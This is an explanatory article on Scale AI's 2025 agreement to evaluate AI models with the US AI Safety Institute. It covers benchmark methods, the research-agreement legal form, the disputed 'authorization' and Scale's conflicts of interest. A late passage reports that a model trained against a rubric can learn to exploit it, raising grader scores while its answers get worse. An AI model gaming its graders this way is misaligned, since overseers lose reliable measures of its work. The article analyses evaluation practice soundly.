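# Scale AI as an authorized evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute

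## The US institute, Scale AI and outside testing of AI models

In February 2025 Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, said it had become the first outside firm authorized to assess AI models on behalf of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). That June, Meta, which builds AI models itself, took a large minority stake in Scale. The first product of the agreement with AISI, a chemistry test called DualChem, came out in October 2026.

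FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* based its account of the authorization on a release from Scale. How much "authorized" means depends on what a test of an AI model can establish, what powers the institute could give Scale, and what kind of company Scale was.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, or what harm it might help someone do. Christina Knight advised AISI on policy before she moved to Scale. In a podcast interview, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), she applies the term to tests of mathematics, coding and logical reasoning, and to tests of how well a model resists people who try to trick it. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models.

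A benchmark might include a school chemistry question, such as which gas forms when hydrochloric acid reacts with chalk, with hydrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and chlorine as answers A to D. The tester sends the question to the model, and a short program compares the letter in the reply with the correct answer, C. The model gets one point for a match and none otherwise. If it answers 150 of 200 such questions correctly, its score is 75%.

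A model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so testers also ask the question without the four options, though the answers then take more work to score. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the method used by the AI Security Institute, the US institute's British counterpart. Subject experts write a rubric, a list of what a fully or partly correct answer must contain, and a second language model grades each reply against it. Staff calibrate the grader model with scores from human experts. For the chalk question, a rubric might give one point for carbon dioxide, one for naming the other products (water and calcium chloride) and one for a balanced equation.

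Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but they leave a lot out. The British institute expects its automated tests to take a few days, and the whole process, including checks and reporting, to take one to two weeks. Its most thorough assessments can take several weeks and include red teaming, in which specialists probe the model's abilities and safeguards. The institute may also run an uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. It warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because a list of questions does not mirror the way people use a model. DualChem is a benchmark, so it is one of the quicker and less thorough kinds of test.

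Knight explains that leaked test answers can also end up in the training data of the next model, which then does very well on the old questions and poorly on slightly different ones. The usual remedy is held-out data, meaning questions that the tester keeps private. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. A private test depends on the discretion of whoever holds it, so the choice of tester matters even when the questions are good.

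Developers test their own models, and they know them best. The British institute argues that a second team may find abilities or weak safeguards that the first one missed. Its main argument is that an outsider can check a company's claims and decide for itself which risks to examine, and that people have reason to trust the results because the outsider has no conflict of interest. Knight adds that many independent researchers cannot afford the computing power that thorough tests need, whereas a government can. State bodies can also draw on national security information.

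That is a good argument for outside testing in general, but it depends mainly on the tester being independent, and a private firm has to establish its independence in a way that a government laboratory mostly does not. The British institute also judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

### The institute and its three names

AISI grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Knight says the order did not name the institute directly. By his account, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced it in early November 2023, and it took shape from February 2024. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's August 2024 release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes the institute's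 purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems through tests, evaluations and guidelines. Knight says that in practice its early mandate centred on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that help to develop other models in harmful ways.

The institute was never a regulator. Knight calls such bodies government-backed scientific offices, and of the ten or so around the world, she names only the European Union's AI Office as having regulatory powers. The Associated Press contrasts the institute's role with government car safety testing in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national safety standards. The AI institute can also run tests, but it depends on companies for access to models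 before release, and the standards it helps write are voluntary.

The institute therefore worked by agreement. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring abilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. That November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after the earlier partnerships were renegotiated. All five companies are large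 developers. Part of Scale's offer in 2025 was to open voluntary testing to companies of other sizes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced AISI's first change of name on 3 June 2025, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, as MacKenzie notes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The department said it aimed to understand what fast-developing systems can do and to find vulnerabilities and threats in systems from the US and abroad, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center would also be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research.

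Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces Lutnick's statement. In it, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but then said that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure to national security standards.

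It is less clear how much the institute's work changed. In an interview recorded before the renaming, Knight said that innovation had always been the goal of AISI's mandate, and that Raimondo used to argue that safety breeds trust, trust leads people to adopt the technology, and adoption leads to innovation. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons remained on the list of concerns. Assessing foreign systems and the state of international competition became an explicit task, as did representing US interests against what the center's page calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

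The second renaming, in autumn 2026, had more to do with vocabulary. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day. The reason given in the order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems far exceed what the old term once described. The new term covers the same technologies, as MeriTalk points out in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. By 12 October press reports were using the center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

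The order explains the new vocabulary but gives no reason for changing the center's work. The current list of tasks, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens almost word for word like the one that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, took from the June 2025 Commerce announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both versions have the center make voluntary agreements with private developers "and evaluators". The center's written remit therefore includes firms like Scale, but neither that phrase nor the rest of the current list gives them any particular status.

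The center is small and unsettled. The Associated Press reports that its funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 it gained and lost a director within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an earlier report by The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that politics or deference to the industry will bias the center's findings, while others expect that closeness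 to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's small size gives it an obvious reason to want outside help with testing, but also limits its ability to check that help.

### Scale AI: from labels to tests

Scale's main business is training data. It started in data labeling, which means attaching the right answer to raw material so that a program can learn from the pair. For example, a worker draws a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph and tags the boxes. After training on enough of these photographs, a self-driving car's software can find pedestrians in untagged ones.

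Language models changed what customers needed. Developers have less use for simple tags when a model has already learned from a vast amount of text, but they need examples of good answers, which only specialists can write on hard subjects. A chemist or a lawyer writes an answer, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Developers also collect preference ratings, for which a person reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one. The developer uses many such ratings to train a scoring program, then adjusts the model towards replies that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

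Rubrics also came to be used in training, because a machine can use an expert's checklist to grade long answers repeatedly without the expert. Practice environments extend this automatic grading to simulated software and office tasks, which a model can attempt thousands of times, learning from the attempts that pass.

Testers make much of the same kind of material that companies supply for training AI models. The British institute scores answers to open-ended questions with expert rubrics, and in some of its cyber tests a model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, with an automatic check for success. The same task can serve as a practice environment in a training run or, if kept private, as a test. A company with experts who write training tasks can therefore readily write tests too. This overlap also raises a question about the company's independence, since it may be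 supplying training material for the models it tests.

Scale was evaluating models for their developers before it had any agreement with AISI. In *SEAL*, its announcement of 8 November 2023, Scale said that many leading developers wrote their own safety criteria and worked with Scale to have experts apply them. It thought this was wasteful because each company started from scratch, often with little outside feedback, and slightly different rules produced inconsistent results. Scale proposed a common set of evaluation products, starting with dangers listed in Biden's executive order, such as AI-enabled biological materials and cybersecurity risks. Its criticism is plausible, though it had a commercial interest in the solution it proposed.

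The new research group for this work was the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, or SEAL. Summer Yue, who had led RLHF research for the chatbot Bard at Google DeepMind, joined to run it. SEAL's main objective was to work with standard-setting bodies on benchmarks for language models. Its planned projects included red teaming, more reproducible tests and automated rating systems. The rating systems would draw on Scale's supply of customized training data, so the lab's plans were partly tied to the data business. Scale also said it would keep selling evaluations tailored to individual customers.

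In 2024 the Defense Department gave Scale a one-year contract to develop a way to test and evaluate the department's large language models. Scale's agreement with AISI came the next year, and SEAL was to lead Scale's side of it.

### Partnership, authorization and accreditation

A partnership is an agreement to work together and does not by itself show that either side is competent or impartial. An authorization is permission to act on behalf of a public body, which may grant it without any published test of competence or independence. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation meets published criteria for competence and impartiality in a stated kind of test, and it involves continuing checks.

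The 2025 news of Scale's selection described it as an authorization. In October 2026, FedScoop called the same arrangement a partnership and reported that its legal form is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which allows a government laboratory and a private party to do research together. The tasks listed on CAISI's page do not include accrediting evaluators.

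## What was announced in February 2025 and what legal form it took

Scale announced its agreement with the institute on Monday 10 February 2025. FedScoop, which had Scale's release in advance, reported in its first sentence that the institute had selected Scale as "the first third-party evaluator authorized to assess AI models on its behalf". The reporter attributed the next sentence, about opening voluntary tests to more developers, to the release but did not attribute the first, so it is unclear whether the word "authorized" came from Scale, the institute or FedScoop.

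### The wording of the announcement

The index of Scale AI's blog, *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, has an entry for 10 February that calls Scale's model evaluations "AISI-approved" and "third-party validated". The announcement itself is more modest. In a copy from January 2026, Scale writes that it and the institute "are partnering to develop improved methods to test frontier AI models", and does not use the words "authorized" or "approved". The post's web address contains the phrase "first independent model evaluator", so Scale evidently made some claim to be first, perhaps in a headline.

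Scale wrote that the work "will include" new evaluations developed with the institute, so the tests in the announcement were still to come. On 10 February the institute probably had nothing to approve except the choice of Scale as a partner, although the term "AISI-approved" suggests that it had examined finished tests and found them good.

There is no evidence that Scale later toned down the announcement, and some evidence that it did not. CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing*, published on 26 February 2025, quoted two sentences from the post that match the 2026 copy word for word, though the rest of the post could have changed. Jamison's *Scale AI, USAI Safety Institute Partner to Advance AI Model Evaluation*, written at the time, described a partnership to develop testing methods and did not mention an authorization. The modest description and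 the stronger one seem to have circulated together from the start.

NIST does not appear to have issued its own release about the agreement. The reports quote Summer Yue, Scale's director of research at the time, and nobody from the institute. When the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, NIST announced them itself, with a statement from Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director. Only the institute could have authorized Scale, so its apparent silence is a reason to be careful with the word "authorized."

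Sehwag (2026), who was Scale's research lead on the project, writes in *Introducing DualChem* that Scale signed its agreement with the institute in February 2025. Some encyclopedia entries give August 2024, which looks like a mix-up with the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. NIST's release of 29 August 2024 names only those two companies, and NIST last updated the page on 4 February 2025, six days before Scale's announcement. The agreements also had different purposes, because OpenAI and Anthropic were opening their own models to the institute, while Scale was offering to help test other companies' models.

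### The planned testing procedure

Scale gave only an outline of how testing would work. The institute and SEAL would first design new tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then volunteer a model before its release, and Scale would test it. The developer would see the results, could use them to improve the model, and would decide whether to send them to the US institute, to institutes in other countries, or to nobody. The US institute would use the data it received to understand the technology better and to inform standards and policies.

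Suppose a start-up gives Scale access to a new coding model, gets back its scores and works on the weak spots before releasing it. Under this plan, the institute would have helped write the test but would learn the result only if the start-up chose to share it. Scale's outline sets no pass mark and gives the institute no part in running individual tests or checking how Scale ran them.

The announcement is not quite consistent about who would write the tests. Scale first describes them as joint work, but later says the agreement lets the US government create benchmarks while independent bodies do the technical testing. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) gives a third account, in which Scale builds and runs the benchmarks while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results for policy. A firm that writes the tests has more room to favour anyone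 than one that only runs them, because it helps decide what counts as good performance. The government then needs people who can judge the questions as well as interpret the scores.

Scale compared the tests to the college readiness tests that American students take. Developers could choose which results to share, as those students often can. But a college can reject an applicant who sends no scores, whereas the institute could not refuse anything to a developer that kept its results private.

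Scale did not say who would pay for the tests. The law on cooperative research agreements bars the institute from giving Scale federal money under such an agreement, so the money would have to come from Scale itself, the developers, or the government under a separate contract.

### What optional sharing does to the evidence

Letting developers decide whether to share their results makes it easier for them to volunteer, but it can also mislead the institute about how common serious problems are. In a hypothetical example, Scale tests ten models and finds a serious problem in four. Developers share a quarter of the bad results and all of the good ones, so the institute receives, on average, one report of a serious problem and six reports without one. It sees a problem rate of one in seven, or 14%, when the true rate among the tested models is 40%.

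The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the proportion of tested models with a serious problem, s the chance that a developer shares a bad result, and t the chance that a developer shares a good one. The proportion of bad results among the reports that arrive is then, on average, about

ps / (ps + (1 − p)t).

In the example, this is 0.1 divided by 0.7. If s and t are equal, the formula reduces to p, whatever their size. So if developers share half of all their results, good and bad alike, the institute expects two bad reports out of five and gets the rate right, although chance matters more with fewer reports. The distortion comes from the gap between s and t, which the institute cannot measure from the reports it receives.

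Scale could have reduced the problem without naming any developer by telling the institute how many models it had tested. In the example, the institute would then know that three results were missing and could work out that between one and four of the ten models had a serious problem. The announcement does not mention such a count, and a count would not include models from developers that expect a bad result and never volunteer.

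Under-reporting seems more likely than over-reporting, because a developer close to a release has obvious reasons to withhold bad results. But a developer that finds its model surprisingly good at something dangerous may want help from government specialists, and so share that result sooner than an unremarkable one.

### Scale's case for outside testing

In February 2025 Scale argued that its tests would give smaller developers access to independent assessment. This would fill a real gap, because the institute's voluntary testing had until then involved only large companies. For a small company, though, the price of the tests would matter as much as their availability. The gain in safety is less certain, because the most capable models tend to come from large developers that can work with the institute directly.

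Scale also wanted developers to test once and use the result in many countries. By its count, ten nations then belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes, including Britain, Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. If each ran its own tests, a developer might have to repeat much the same process several times. Avoiding this repetition depends on the other institutes accepting Scale's results, and Scale named none that had agreed to do so. It hoped to set up similar programs with other members of the network, and that October it announced a memorandum of understanding with Korea's institute (Scale AI, 2025). Such agreements could lead to a common test, but each institute would still have to decide whether it trusted the method.

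Third, Scale argued that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive and would probably still not meet demand. This is a reasonable point for an institute as small as the American one, but without staff to check the tests, the institute would save money and come to depend on its supplier's word. Outside testing was not quick either, since DualChem took another twenty months to appear.

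As evidence of its competence, Scale pointed to SEAL's earlier work. SEAL had contributed to WMDP, a benchmark that measures models' knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity that people can use for good or harm. It had developed BrowserArt, a stress test for AI systems that use a web browser, and had studied how well people can break a model's safeguards over several turns of conversation. With the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, it had just published Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of reasoning. This work is good evidence that SEAL could build tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show whether Scale was independent of the developers.

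Scale made a fuller case in its May 2026 post. Anthropic had restricted early access to a model that it said could write working hacking tools, and OpenAI had followed with its own cyber model. Scale complained that in both cases the developer decided who had time to prepare. It also objected that under the existing system governments might never get the information they needed, that developers controlled what was tested, how it was tested and what became public, and that laboratory tests missed weaknesses that hostile users would find.

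Two of these objections apply to Scale's own 2025 plan, which let developers choose whether to submit their models and whether to share the results with the government. In the 2026 version, outside evaluators report their findings to the government, and developers give access before release under formal agreements. Scale thought this needed no new law or agency. It wrote that the access developers gave was ad hoc and that a systematic approach "should be required", but did not explain who would require it without a new law.

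Scale also changed the subject of the tests in its 2026 post. The three subjects it had named in 2025 were all general abilities. It now argued that benchmarks of general ability measure how powerful a model is, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Scale acknowledged that Chinese developers would not volunteer for American tests, and it wanted the government to be able to assess their models within days of release. That aim is sensible, but a voluntary service for developers could not achieve it.

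### The political moment

The announcement came three weeks after President Trump returned to office. On 23 January he had signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which NIST later cited as a basis for the work of its AI research consortium. An order by President Biden had led to the institute's creation, and its future was now uncertain. Kelly was leaving as director. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the institute went through significant changes at the start of Trump's term.

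The announcement came in the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris. FedScoop reported that Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, would attend the summit. On 14 February the British AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute.

Scale's announcement suited this climate. It presented testing as voluntary and efficient, a way for developers to improve a model's performance and for governments to save money, with little mention of danger. That does not mean Scale or the institute designed the agreement for the new administration. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop in 2026 that the idea grew out of the company's contacts with the institute when it was first set up, under Biden. He said Scale had the expertise and capacity to build good evaluations, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together.

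### How a cooperative research agreement works

Scale's agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a legal form Congress created in 1986 and codified at 15 U.S.C. § 3710a. Scale calls its agreement "collaborative", but the statute uses "cooperative". In a CRADA, a federal laboratory and its partner each contribute resources to specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. The partner can be a company, university, nonprofit, state or other body.

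Both sides can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the outside partner can provide money. The institute could therefore lend Scale a chemist or let it use a secure room, but it could not pay Scale's question writers. Scale could pay the institute, which could use the money to hire people for the project without counting them against its staff limits. There is no public sign that Scale made such a payment. The definition also excludes procurement contracts, so the government would have needed a different kind of agreement to buy tests from Scale.

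The laboratory director chooses the partner. Under the statute, the director must give special consideration to small businesses, and preference to business units in the US that agree to manufacture resulting inventions substantially in the country. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director must also consider, as appropriate, whether that government allows American organisations to make similar agreements. The head of the parent agency can reserve thirty days to reject an agreement or ask for changes. None of these rules requires a competition or a test of the partner's competence or impartiality.

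NIST can still hold an open call. When it set up a consortium for the institute in 2023, it published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) inviting organisations to send letters of interest, and those it accepted were to sign a consortium CRADA. Fenkell's account of the Scale agreement describes only contacts between the company and the institute, with no such call. Choosing a partner this way is lawful and probably quite normal for joint research, but outsiders can infer little from the choice about how Scale compared with other possible testers.

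The statute's conflict-of-interest rules concern federal staff. Each agency must review its standards of conduct to ensure they cover situations likely to arise from these agreements, such as a current or former employee negotiating one. If an agency cannot resolve such conflicts under existing law, it must propose changes to Congress. The statute has no corresponding rule about a partner's customers. This suits its purpose, because a company that helps a laboratory develop a better battery is expected to have a commercial interest in batteries. However, it is a problem if a company hired to test something has an interest in the result.

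The intellectual property rules also reflect the aim of getting inventions to market. The partner can keep its own employees' inventions, normally in return for giving the government a free licence to use them. It can also choose to take an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement. A benchmark consists mostly of questions, answers and software, so data and copyright rules matter more here than patent rules. The best guide to the data and copyright rules is NIST's model text, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018). Scale's agreement may differ from it, because the model has an appendix for changes to the standard terms.

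Under the model text, the two sides share all the data they produce in the joint work, and each can use it for its own purposes. The partner can copyright what its staff write alone, but anything NIST employees write or co-write has no copyright in the US. On these terms, Scale could use jointly written questions in its commercial testing, but it would have to keep them secret to keep them out of training data, since copyright would not protect them.

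The law partly supports that secrecy. The laboratory may not disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential business information. It can also protect comparable information from the joint research for up to five years, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. Five years is a long time for an AI benchmark, so held-out questions could stay private for as long as they were useful, but outside researchers could not check them. A developer that tests with Scale is not a party to the agreement, so this protection covers what Scale gives the institute more clearly than what the developer sends on its own. The developer might have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information.

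The commitments in the model text are fairly light. The partners promise reasonable efforts, and either can leave with thirty days' notice. Each has thirty days to review the other's planned publications, but only for confidential information and unprotected inventions, so it cannot block findings it dislikes. Neither guarantees that any product of the work is fit for a particular purpose. NIST can end the agreement at once if a foreign company or government takes control of the other partner. This clause would not have applied when Meta later bought a minority stake in Scale.

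Neither Scale nor NIST appears to have published the signed agreement. The statute requires each agency to keep a record of its CRADAs but does not require it to publish them. In the model text, an appendix contains the research plan, which sets out the work, its aims and its duration. Scale's version of that appendix would show whether the agreement covered testing other companies' models or only developing the tests. A member of the public could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though NIST might have to withhold parts of it.

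### Whether the agreement could authorize Scale to test for the state

On a plain reading of the statute, a CRADA cannot by itself give a company authority to test on the government's behalf. Section 3710a lets laboratories do research with outside partners and share the results, but it has no provision for delegating a public function to those partners.

The institute also had little authority to delegate. A garage that carries out compulsory vehicle inspections can fail a car, and the owner may not be allowed to drive it, because one rule makes inspection compulsory and another lets approved garages do it. AI developers were under no such rule, so a bad result from the institute or Scale would not have stopped them from releasing a model.

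NIST's model text also rules out a weaker reading of "on its behalf", in which Scale acted as the institute's agent and a test by Scale counted as a test by the institute. Under that text, the two sides are independent parties and not each other's agents. They are also not joint venturers or partners, so even "partnership" would be wrong in the strict legal sense.

Scale's promise that developers could keep their results from the institute raises another difficulty. If Scale's tests of their models were part of the joint research, then under the model text the results would be data from the agreement, which Scale would have to exchange with NIST. Either the signed agreement made an exception, or the tests were outside it and Scale would run them as its own business, using methods it had developed with the government. In the second case, it would be hard to say that Scale was testing on the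 institute's behalf.

The best counterargument is that the statute leaves an agency's other powers intact. NIST could have authorized Scale in a separate document, or the two sides could have changed the standard terms, but neither Scale's posts nor FedScoop's reports mention either. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* covers an exploratory program in which NIST evaluates AI systems submitted by outside providers. It states that NIST will not use the program to test systems for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. Since NIST disclaimed those purposes for tests it ran itself, it seems unlikely that it gave Scale a wider role through a research agreement.

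The institute may have authorized Scale in a looser sense, by agreeing to design tests with the company and, according to Scale, to use any results that developers chose to send. Developers might value knowing that the institute had helped to write the test, but this arrangement does not amount to approval of Scale's service. Under the model text, neither side endorses the other's products or services, and neither may use the other's name in related advertising. If the signed agreement kept those terms, Scale took a risk by using the phrase "AISI-approved" on its blog.

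Fenkell's 2026 account fits the narrower reading. He told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and he described Scale's role as building the tests.

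## Conflicts of interest from Scale's work for AI developers and government

The developers whose models Scale offered to test were also the main buyers of its training data. This is a conflict of interest because those sales could bias Scale's work as an evaluator, whether or not they do. Scale also sells to the government that would read the results.

### Scale's customers and revenue

Scale does not publish its contracts, so the best figures come from unnamed sources and company documents. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million. Reuters' unnamed sources said that Google, the largest customer, paid about $150 million of that, or 17%, and one said Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Weinberg and Huang (2025), in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead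 of Share Sale*, took the same revenue total from company documents, so that figure is fairly solid. They added that Scale had told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion.

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI bought from Scale too. Meta had been a customer since 2019, according to South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up’s independence after Meta deal* (2025), and The Information also listed Amazon and Nvidia as customers. OpenAI spent far less than Google and had decided to pull back some months before June 2025, so its orders may already have been falling when Scale signed with the institute. The Information listed Anthropic among developers that had paid "startups like Scale", which does not establish that Anthropic bought from Scale itself.

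Some of these customers were also part-owners. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon were among the investors when Scale raised $1 billion in May 2024 (AIwire, 2024). These ties predated Scale's agreement with the institute.

Scale labeled data for self-driving car companies and the US government, but most of its revenue came from makers of generative models, according to Reuters' sources. These companies paid for access to Scale's network of specialists, and Reuters reported that one annotation could cost as much as $100.

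Several large customers, including OpenAI, left or cut back after Meta bought its stake in June 2025, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. Scale's revenue still held up. Scale AI (2026) called 2025 its biggest year, with over $1 billion in new business, and said its data business was now profitable. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, gave an annual run rate of a billion dollars, which is projected from a recent period and can exceed the year's actual revenue. The job site Simplify's company profile, *Scale AI*, cites Forbes for revenue of nearly $1 billion.

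It is less clear who the buyers are in 2026. Scale AI's front page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, claims that 90% of the world's leading generative AI model builders "are powered by Scale". It does not define "leading" or specify whether past customers are included. Meta is the only large developer it names. According to Simplify, Forbes estimates that Meta has promised yearly purchases through 2030 equal to nearly half of Scale's sales. If that is right, Scale now depends on Meta far more than it ever depended on Google.

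### What a harsh report could cost

A developer that buys other services from its evaluator can take that business elsewhere if it dislikes a test report. Suppose a client pays a firm $100 million a year for training data and $1 million to test a new model. The firm finds a serious problem and thinks a blunt report would raise the chance of losing the data contract by two percentage points. The expected cost of that report is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, twice the fee for the test. A firm that only tests models would risk just its $1 million contract, so the same two-point increase would have an expected cost of $20,000.

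These sums are revenue, so the lost profit would be smaller. But if the two firms have similar margins, the data seller still stands to lose a hundred times as much. With the $200 million Google had reportedly planned to spend, the expected cost would be $4 million.

A firm that softens its reports also risks being found out. If the chance of exposure is 5%, honesty pays for the data seller only if exposure would cost it at least $40 million (5% of which is $2 million). For the firm that only tests, the threshold is $400,000. Scale would therefore need a much stronger deterrent than a specialist tester. This doesn't mean that Scale would cheat, because it could well lose $40 million in a scandal, given that developers also buy its data on trust.

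The two percentage points are invented, and there is no good evidence for a real figure. A threat to leave would have been credible, because Scale's core business was concentrated in a few customers and two of Reuters' sources said the structure of data-labeling contracts would let Google move its work quickly. But the customers who left in 2025 were worried about Meta learning their plans, so their departure does not show that a developer would drop Scale over a bad score.

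The form of the test also limits what a biased tester could do. When a program compares answers with a fixed key, the tester can't quietly raise a score. The tester has more room for judgement when choosing the questions, deciding how many attempts a model gets, and writing the summary for officials. Under Scale's 2025 plan, the developer could keep its results private, which would reduce the pressure on Scale. The 2026 proposal would restore that pressure by having evaluators report to the government.

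Evaluators that only test models have a milder form of the same problem, because they can depend on developers for access even if they charge nothing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a disclosure by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, although it otherwise takes no payment from them. Payment still matters, since pollution auditors in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, reported more accurately when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

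Scale has said little about these conflicts of interest. In its February 2025 announcement, it called outside testers "independent entities" and did not mention that it sold data to the developers it hoped to test. In its May 2026 post, it said that "risks can be impartially evaluated" and presented its work with leading model builders as experience. Neither post describes a barrier between the people who sell data and those who write test reports, or commits Scale to disclosing what a tested developer pays it for other services. Disclosing those payments would take little effort and would let officials judge how much weight to give a favourable result.

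### Training material and test questions from one firm

Scale sells training material that makes models better at particular tasks, and its tests measure how well models do those tasks. If the training material resembles the tests, the models of Scale's customers will score higher than equally good models from other developers.

Held-out data prevents the crudest version of this, because a model cannot memorise an answer that its developer never received. But the tester's company can still sell similar questions as training data. For example, the tester might keep private the earlier question about which gas forms when hydrochloric acid reacts with chalk, while a colleague writes a training question about the reaction of hydrochloric acid with baking soda, which also produces carbon dioxide. A model that learns from the second question is more likely to answer the first correctly.

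The scoring rules can carry over in the same way. Suppose a firm's experts habitually give one point for naming the other products and another for a balanced equation. A model trained on answers graded by those experts will tend to include both without being asked. It earns two points that another developer's model might miss, even if that model knows just as much chemistry.

Test questions written in private also become less secret as they are used. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. A contract can forbid this, or the tester can run the model on a machine it controls.

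Scale Labs, the company's research site, published a small example of Scale's data improving a model's score on Scale's own test. In April 2026, its researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 3,000 samples from a Scale dataset on using software tools over several steps. They then tested it on Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark and reported significant improvement in both of their measures.

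There is nothing improper about that result, since the dataset was meant to teach tool use and MCP Atlas is meant to measure it. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain is general skill and how much is familiarity with how Scale sets problems. A comparable test from an unrelated group would help. If a model's score rose from 40% to 60% on Scale's test but only from 40% to 45% on the other, most of the gain would probably not carry over to other kinds of work.

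In September 2026, Scale's researchers described a related problem in which a model trained against a rubric can learn to exploit it, so that the grader's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. They were writing about training, and proposed a simple change to reduce the effect. But a firm that used similar rubrics in a test might not notice the decline, because its grader would reward the same tricks.

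Max Fenkell told FedScoop that DualChem's data was held out and that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so Scale could not steer the first test towards a field in which its customers were strong. These are real safeguards, but Scale does not appear to have said whether DualChem's question writers also write chemistry training material, or whether its staff may use what they learned from the project in data it sells. A rule that kept the two groups of writers separate for a year or two would solve much of the problem, though Scale would lose some of its best chemists from one group or the other.

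### Finding faults and selling the repair

A data company also has a reason to find faults in the models it evaluates, because it can sell the training data to fix them. The faults may be real, but the developer cannot easily tell whether the company would have reported them if another firm were going to supply the data.

Scale has sold both model testing and training data for some time. Scale AI's *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector* (2024) advertised a testing product called Scale Evaluation and named OpenAI and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) as users. By April 2025, two months after the agreement with the institute, the product could find a model's weak points and flag where more training data would help, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scale AI*. A developer could then buy that data from Scale.

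A tester that also sells training data is often useful to a developer. A team that learns its model reasons badly in Portuguese wants to fix the problem, and the people who found it may be well placed to write the training data. The developer can also check the diagnosis on its own model before spending much. The arrangement is more awkward when a government reads the same results, because officials may treat a long list of weaknesses as a measure of danger when it partly reflects what the tester has to sell.

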